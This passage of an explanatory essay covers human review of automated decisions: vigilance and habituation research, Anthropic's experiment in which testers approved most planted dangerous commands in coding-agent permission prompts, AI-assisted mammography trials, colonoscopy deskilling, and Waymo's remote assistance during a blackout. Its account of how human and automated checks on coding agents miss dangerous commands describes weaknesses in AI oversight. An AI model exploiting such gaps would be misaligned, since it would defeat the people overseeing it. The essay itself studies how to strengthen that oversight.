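d′ = z(share of dangerous commands blocked) − z(share of harmless commands blocked)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%.

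The table shows three ways in which an invented reviewer could go from catching 84% of dangerous commands to catching half of them.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Needs a stronger impression before blocking | 50% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Has become worse at telling commands apart | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Approves 40% of commands without reading them | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |

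The catch rate is the same in the last three rows, so only the results for harmless commands show what went wrong. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same criticism of vigilance studies that report only how many signals people detected. The remedy depends on the cause, so a reviewer who has become too reluctant to block might block more readily after a reminder of the harm a missed attack can do, but one who can't tell the commands apart needs better information about them.

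Researchers still disagree about which change causes the vigilance decrement. Early experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory suggested that the criterion changed, while others found a loss of sensitivity. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority, by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale, which psychologists would usually call medium to large.

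Later critics argued that some of this loss was an artefact, because people almost never raise false alarms in many vigilance tasks. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful commands in the first half of a session and 70% in the second, and never blocks a harmless one, the formula shows a loss of sensitivity even if the reviewer only became more reluctant to block. That reluctance would normally lower the false-alarm rate too, but the rate was already zero.

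One group tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. Some participants also saw the names of other animals, which were easy enough to mistake for targets to cause false alarms. When the researchers compared only these names with the targets, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the change in criterion remained. A reanalysis of another large study explained the results by lapses, in which people failed to respond for a while, instead of a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but that the critics go too far if they reject such losses in every situation.

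### Habituation to warnings

People also respond less to things they have seen before, even in a short session. This is called habituation. Brain-imaging experiments by Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that activity in visual areas of the brain dropped when people saw the same security warning again. The drop was smaller when the warning looked different each time.

Users are likely to become habituated to permission prompts from coding agents, since the prompts look alike and nearly always deserve the same answer. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it argued that users had stopped reading the prompts, and it supported the claim with an experiment.

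### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands.

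The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's counts of the disagreements make it possible to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. People were a poor backup for the check in this experiment because they were even less likely to notice the dangers it had missed.

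Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. The later commands were probably not much harder to recognise, since the check caught early and late commands at about the same rate.

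Even if tiredness or habituation caused the whole decline, it would explain few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as testers did early in a session, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved 874. Most of the failure was present from early on, so a shorter queue alone would not have fixed it.

The study's design makes the 13.6% hard to apply to ordinary developers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, or more eager to finish the task. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "developers" in a chart caption, so it is unclear how much experience they had with such commands. Developers with their own files at stake might do considerably better, although a real deadline could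 make them hurry.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and used the result to justify changing it. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

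The largest gap is that Anthropic does not report the false-alarm rate, meaning how many of the experiment's harmless commands the testers or the check would have blocked. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use, which suggests that it is selective. But that figure comes from different commands, and in the same data the check missed 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 11% in the experiment.

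How to interpret the testers' result depends on how often they refused harmless prompts, and that figure is missing. If they refused 3% of them, their d′ was about 0.8, which means they could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and better explanations of each command would help. If they refused only 0.1%, their d′ was about 2.0, which means they could tell the commands apart reasonably well but hardly ever acted on it, and it would help if they were more willing to refuse.

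The experiment also didn't separate the effects of repetition and rarity. Each tester saw only one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones, so some would probably have missed it even without getting tired.

### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. This is called the low-prevalence effect. The images stayed on the screen until people responded, so a moment's distraction could not explain the increase in misses, although it might explain a missed radar signal.

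Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets appeared in 1–30% of images with searches where they appeared in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.80 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Rarity therefore moves a reviewer from the first row of the earlier table to the second.

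The true shift may be smaller. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which could mean that some weaker results were never published. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Few of the studies went below 1%, where most real screening takes place.

Two of their other results are relevant to reviewers. Expertise made no significant difference, and the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In a search with few targets, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Developers may get similar feedback from a coding agent, because every approved command that runs without trouble seems to confirm that approving it was correct.

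One type of target can also be rare while others are common. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who regularly catches one kind of dangerous request might still miss another that has hardly ever come up.

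### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how the rarity of cancer affects radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms to a hospital's screening queue, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer.

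| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in normal work. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible.

A change in criterion doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in normal work. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have flagged about 10% of the healthy cases in normal work, not 20%. These are rough calculations from pooled results, and the difference in flagged healthy cases could be due to chance. But the calculations suggest that some radiologists also saw less in normal work, perhaps because they stopped looking sooner.

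Evans and colleagues could not make the two settings identical, so something other than rarity might explain part of the gap. A hospital can't raise the share of cancers to 50% without its radiologists noticing, and nobody can read thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory to bring the share down to 1%. The researchers doubt that motivation contributed to the gap, since the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real.

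Airport screeners show the same pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners checked X-rays of five sets of bags. Only the fourth set contained many weapons. Screeners were better at finding weapons in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

It is less clear why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets, and in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* they attribute the misses to wandering attention. In simple searches, some misses happen because people have pressed "nothing here" so often that they press it by reflex. Letting them correct their last answer removes many of these errors, but it doesn't help in harder searches.

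*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other remedies that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them where they hadn't looked. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Disabling an approval button for five seconds may therefore achieve little if the reviewer spends those seconds expecting to approve.

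### Planted test items

A more promising remedy is to plant some targets so that they are less rare. Airports in many countries already do this, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. Their software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could measure their own miss rates the same way.

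Becker and colleagues tested whether planted items also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which had a T. Adding 50 planted displays with feedback made the students better at finding the real Ts. Spreading the planted displays through the session worked as well as putting extra targets in one block.

In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. When a letter made up a fifth of the planted targets, students got slightly better at finding it, and the improvement grew with the letter's share. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, showing people a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

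Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. Students found 75.6% of the real targets with planted displays and 68.0% without, although in displays with no target they looked at about the same number of letters in both conditions. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often. The students had learned from the planted items what to look for, but they did not search more thoroughly.

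An operator can plant only the kinds of danger that somebody has already thought of, which is a serious limitation for a system that asks about unfamiliar inputs. A reviewer who often sees planted requests to delete a database may get better at noticing those requests without getting better at noticing a kind of harm that nobody has seen.

Planted items may also only make people more willing to report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same amount of work. Either two people searched every image, or one person did and used the time saved to search planted images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, planting increased both detections and false alarms, and sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore advised against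 a clinical trial. Their participants were not radiologists and knew about the planted images.

Becker and colleagues, by contrast, found no increase in false alarms and concluded that sensitivity had improved. But false alarms were so rare in their experiments, around 1–2% at most, that a small change in criterion would have been hard to detect. The eye movements are better evidence that the students were searching differently.

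A change in criterion can still be worthwhile. Suppose one in 1,000 queries is dangerous, and planted items move the reviewer in the earlier table from the second row back to the first. In 100,000 queries, the reviewer would catch about 34 more dangerous commands and block about 13,600 more harmless ones, or 400 for each additional catch. That would be worthwhile if the dangerous command wipes a hospital's records and a needless block delays work by a minute, but not if the worst outcome is a lost draft.

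### Better AI and less effort

Reviewers may also try less hard when they trust the system. The economic model by Athey, Bryan and Gans predicts this, and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested it with professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The recruiters assessed job applications using recommendations from an AI system whose quality Dell'Acqua varied. Those with the better system put in less effort, followed its recommendations more readily, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse system.

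The recruiters saw a recommendation with every application. A system that defers could withhold its own answer, which would leave the reviewer nothing to copy. The experiment therefore applies more directly to prompts such as "the agent wants to run this command, approve?", where the system has already proposed an action and the easiest response is to agree.

### When to interrupt

An operator can also change when the system asks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in the third of ten steps. It has to redo eight steps if the user checks only at the end, but three if the user also checks after the fifth step. Checking after every step would reduce that to one, but would interrupt the user ten times.

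In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that chooses when a user should check an agent's work to minimize the expected total time. They first watched eight people deal with an agent's errors. The participants repeatedly checked the work, figured out what had gone wrong, corrected it and redid the later steps. Then 48 participants supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, both with checks at the points the model chose and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the time per task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

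The comparison was with checking only at the end, so it doesn't show how much choosing when to interrupt contributed. Checks at regular intervals might save nearly as much time. The result does show that people can prefer more frequent interruptions if they save work. The participants also had real mistakes to find, whereas a reviewer whose agent is almost always right would rarely have any.

### Whether unfamiliar queries hold attention

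A system that asks only about unfamiliar inputs should send fewer and more varied queries than one that asks about everything. Reviewers may well read them more carefully. In the warning experiments, people habituated less when the warnings looked different, and users of Claude Code reject an agent's overall plan far more often than a single command. Fewer queries also leave more time for breaks.

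The share of queries that reveal a real problem probably matters more than how varied the queries are. In the earlier example of ranking a million inputs by novelty, 25% of the inputs on the shortest list were novel, but only 0.47% of those on the longest. If the novel inputs are the ones that need correcting, reviewing the short list is closer to the laboratory session in Evans and colleagues' study, and reviewing the long list is closer to normal screening. A novelty trigger with many false alarms would therefore lose much of its advantage, even if its queries were varied.

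Unfamiliar queries are also harder, which could cancel the benefit. Vigilance declines sooner in difficult tasks. A reviewer who has never seen a type of problem doesn't know which details to check, and Becker and colleagues found that people look first for what they have recently seen. Even varied queries can become routine if they all appear in the same box with the same two buttons and the right answer is nearly always "approve".

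None of the experiments described here compared queries chosen for novelty with routine ones. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same number of queries, including the same dangerous requests. The harmless queries would be unusual for one group and ordinary for the other. The researchers would need to record how often each group refused harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, because a group that refused more dangerous requests might just be refusing more requests of every kind.

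## Clinical trials of selective human reading

Breast-screening programmes have tested the selective use of experts in hundreds of thousands of women, and can check the results against cancers that appear later. In Germany, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women screened. AI can reduce this work in two ways. In decision referral, the AI decides alone when it is confident and refers the other cases to a radiologist. In risk-based triage, the AI's estimate of cancer risk determines how many radiologists read each mammogram.

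### Decision referral on past mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated decision referral with records from the German screening programme. Their model scored each mammogram from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning cancer was more likely. The system classified mammograms below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. For mammograms in between, the researchers used a radiologist's original decision.

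At two screening sites that had contributed no training data, the model found 84.6% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. But it was more accurate than the radiologists on the mammograms it scored very high or very low, so the model and radiologists together did better than either alone. The table shows the results at those two sites as the researchers moved the lower threshold and kept the upper one fixed.

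| Mammograms correctly cleared by AI alone | Cancers found | Healthy women not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (radiologist only) | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

Sending more mammograms to the radiologist had diminishing returns for cancer detection. Lowering the share cleared without a radiologist from 73.8% to 63.0% added 1.5 percentage points to the share of cancers found, while lowering it from 53.1% to 44.5% added only 0.3 points.

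The data included only cancers that the original pair of radiologists had found between them, so the simulation could not test the system on cancers that both had missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the AI's confident decisions. Vara, which was developing the system, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, is a learning-to-defer method for existing AI systems. It uses past cases to identify the AI scores at which a clinician would be more reliable than the AI. Its evaluation also used past records, so it could not show how clinicians would behave once the AI was making some of the decisions.

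### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. It could have saved at most about half, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

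The researchers measured what screening missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The table's detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

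| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women not flagged | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so Lund University's headline of "fewer missed cancer cases" is true of the count, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, though Gommers and colleagues present those figures as descriptive, not as a test.

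The published percentages imply that AI-supported reading found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. AI support probably found some of the other 64 or so one screening round earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

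MASAI changed both the number of radiologists reading each mammogram and the help they received from the software. Its results support the two changes together, but can't show how much of the improvement came from giving the riskiest mammograms a second reader. The software's marks might have raised detection just as much if two radiologists had read every mammogram.

### The PRAIM study

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results with a commercial version of Vara's decision-referral system. Unlike in the simulation, two radiologists still read every mammogram, and the AI only advised them.

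The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the mammograms it rated most suspicious to be normal, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 160 women screened.

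The 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, so assignment was not random. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers had used the software. Some radiologists used it to read the mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to their usual program for the others, which moved cancers into the comparison group.

The researchers corrected the comparison by giving more weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be in either group. After the correction, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Without the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the measured benefit depends on it. When the researchers ran the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, they found almost no difference, which is some evidence that the correction works. The share of women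 called back for further tests was about the same in both groups.

PRAIM did not measure how much reading time the AI saved. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal mammograms may be quicker to read even without the tag. The 2025 paper also had no data on interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to count.

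### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%. The AI group's advantage in cancer detection would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%, because radiologists had found just 20 cancers among the group's 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal.

Those 20 cancers may be an undercount. The radiologists knew about the tag and typically spent 16 seconds on each of these mammograms. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had classed as normal, or about one in 4,300, compared with one in 7,700 among the tagged mammograms. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but with so few cancers, chance or differences between the groups could also explain the lower rate.

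Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested automatic clearance in a trial of 31,301 women in Spain. They applied two strategies to each woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read all the images without AI. In the other, the AI alone cleared images with a risk score of 1 to 7 out of 10, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because every woman's images also received the standard reading, no woman depended on the AI alone.

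The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. Standard reading found 198 cancers, a rate of 6.3 per 1,000. With ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and called back more women for tests. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, the rates of cancer detection and callbacks stayed about the same, as AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports.

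This paired design shows which cancers one strategy found and the other missed. It cannot show cancers that both missed, which appear only in later follow-up. MASAI's results on interval cancers do not provide this information, because a radiologist read every mammogram in that trial.

Automatic clearance also changes the mix of examinations that radiologists read. If nearly all of the 198 cancers were among the 11,384 examinations left for them, about 1.7% of those examinations showed cancer, compared with 0.6% of the full set. That should weaken the low-prevalence effect a little, though cancers would still be rare.

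A much larger British trial, EDITH, had begun recruiting by early December 2026 and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) explains that the trial tests whether AI can replace the second of two human readers. One person will therefore still read each mammogram. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

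### Risk scores and unfamiliar images

MASAI and the Spanish trial sorted images by estimated cancer risk. The German system used the same kind of score and treated very high and very low values as confident. None of these systems selected images for extra human reading because they were unfamiliar. If a new scanner made tumours look fainter, the software might rate images with cancer as low risk, and those images would get one human reader instead of two, or none.

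The German studies provide some evidence that ordinary variation does little harm. Leibig and colleagues' system kept its advantage at two new sites, although these were in the same country and used scanner makes already in the dataset. PRAIM covered equipment from five manufacturers. The developers of its AI system had set the threshold to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal, and in use the system tagged 56.7%.

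In the Spanish trial, the AI cleared 63.6% of examinations, while Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that about 70% receive scores of 1 to 7. A hospital that had planned for radiologists to read only the other 30% would have had about a fifth more examinations to read than planned.

Updating the software can also change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers it stayed at about 45%, so under MASAI's rule more than half of the women with these cancers would have had only one reader. Some of the cancers may not yet have been visible to a second reader either.

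Good overall results can also hide a complete failure on rare cases. MASAI's AI group had about 420 cancers. If one unusual type made up 1% of them and the AI caused radiologists to miss every case, that would add about four interval cancers to a total of 82, too few to distinguish from chance variation. Finding such a failure would require checking images from new scanners or unusual patients separately, or having humans read a sample of cleared images.

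### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Selective reading depends on reviewers staying skilled while the AI does more of the work. The best-known evidence that they may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen, but the doctor still carries out every examination, so colonoscopy with AI is not an example of deferral.

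Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

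| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when working without it.

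Other changes could also explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its colorectal screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months.

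The results with AI switched on fit that objection, since a heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% from before they had any AI help, although this smaller difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

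Two later studies found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

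This was not an exact replication, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation because only half of the examination rooms had AI. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline over three years. However, the study took place at a single centre, and the doctors' growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

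Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to published letters about their study, describing it as a way to generate hypotheses and calling for rigorous trials. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI reliably takes over one part. They recommended that hospitals schedule regular practice without AI and separately measure performance with and without it.

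## Operating records of robotaxis and coding agents

Companies that run robotaxis and coding agents publish much less about their systems' mistakes than breast-screening programmes do, which can count the cancers they missed because the tumours eventually become apparent. Most of what outsiders know about how robotaxis and coding agents consult people comes from company figures, official inquiries and a few public failures.

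### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). When a car's software is uncertain about something, it can send a remote assistant a specific question, such as whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus with active signals. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the software can reject their answers.

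In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an assistant in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad.

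Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask a human for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Markey asked seven companies how often their cars do this, and all seven refused to answer. According to *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Waymo told Markey that it keeps detailed records of these requests but called the number per mile "not material".

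The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often the cars ask for help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet drives over four million miles a week, which leaves less than 11 seconds of an assistant's time per mile. If a request takes 30 seconds, the cars can ask at most about once every three miles, though the real rate could be a hundredth of that.

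A more cautious car requests help more often, so a high query rate would not show that the cars drive badly. But without the rate, people outside the companies can't tell whether a car that rarely requests help drives well or just has a high threshold for requesting it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. In some cases they also ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait at the intersection for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

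The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and the assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for answers stood still at intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

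Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made fewer than one long stop for every four signals they crossed.

These stops still did harm. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and at least three cars hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

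Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Before Waymo had explained the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants would have to free the car at the front first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

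### Why independent requests are a bad guide to staffing

Waymo keeps its request rates secret, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. A power cut then causes 500 of the cars to send one every three minutes.

| | Ordinary hour | Hour with a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the 500 affected cars | 500 | 10,000 |
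| Requests from the other 2,500 cars | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Total requests | 3,000 | 12,500 |
| Assistants needed | 25 | 104 |

Seventy assistants can answer 8,400 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, about 45 of them are idle, but during the power cut, requests exceed the group's capacity by 4,100 an hour.

The queue eventually stops growing because a car waiting for an answer does not send another question. If each affected car drives for three minutes between an answer and its next question, the queue settles at a length where each question stops a car for about two minutes. About 200 of the 500 affected cars are then standing still at any moment, along with about 80 cars in parts of the country where the lights are working, because they share the same assistants.

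A manager who looked only at ordinary days would miss the danger of a power cut. If the cars' requests are independent, the number of assistants busy at once averages 25 with a standard deviation of 5, so a staff of 45 is nearly always enough and 70 seems excessive. In a power cut the requests are no longer independent, because whatever makes one car unsure makes all the cars around it unsure at the same time.

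This mistake becomes more tempting as a fleet grows, because random ups and downs partly cancel out in a large fleet. By the same standard, a company with 3,000 cars needs 15 assistants per 1,000 cars, while one with 30,000 needs only about 10. But a power cut that affects a sixth of the fleet requires about 35 assistants per 1,000 cars at either size.

However, the affected cars all send nearly the same request, so one answer can serve many of them. Since the blackout, Waymo has made it possible for staff to mark a region as having a power cut, and the cars there use that information to cross dark intersections with fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's director of product management told city officials that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo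 has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that aren't working.

This fits the congestion models described earlier, in which a longer queue justifies letting the system act on less certain answers. The added risk depends on how often assistants had been telling cars not to go, which Waymo has not disclosed. If they approved practically every request, not asking adds almost no risk. If they stopped one car in 200 from driving into cross traffic, not asking would lead to ten dangerous crossings in a blackout that would otherwise have produced 2,000 such requests.

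Marking a region as without power does not show whether the intersection in front of a car is clear. Both changes also apply only to traffic lights, so a flood or a sudden road closure could again cause hundreds of cars to send questions to the assistants at once.

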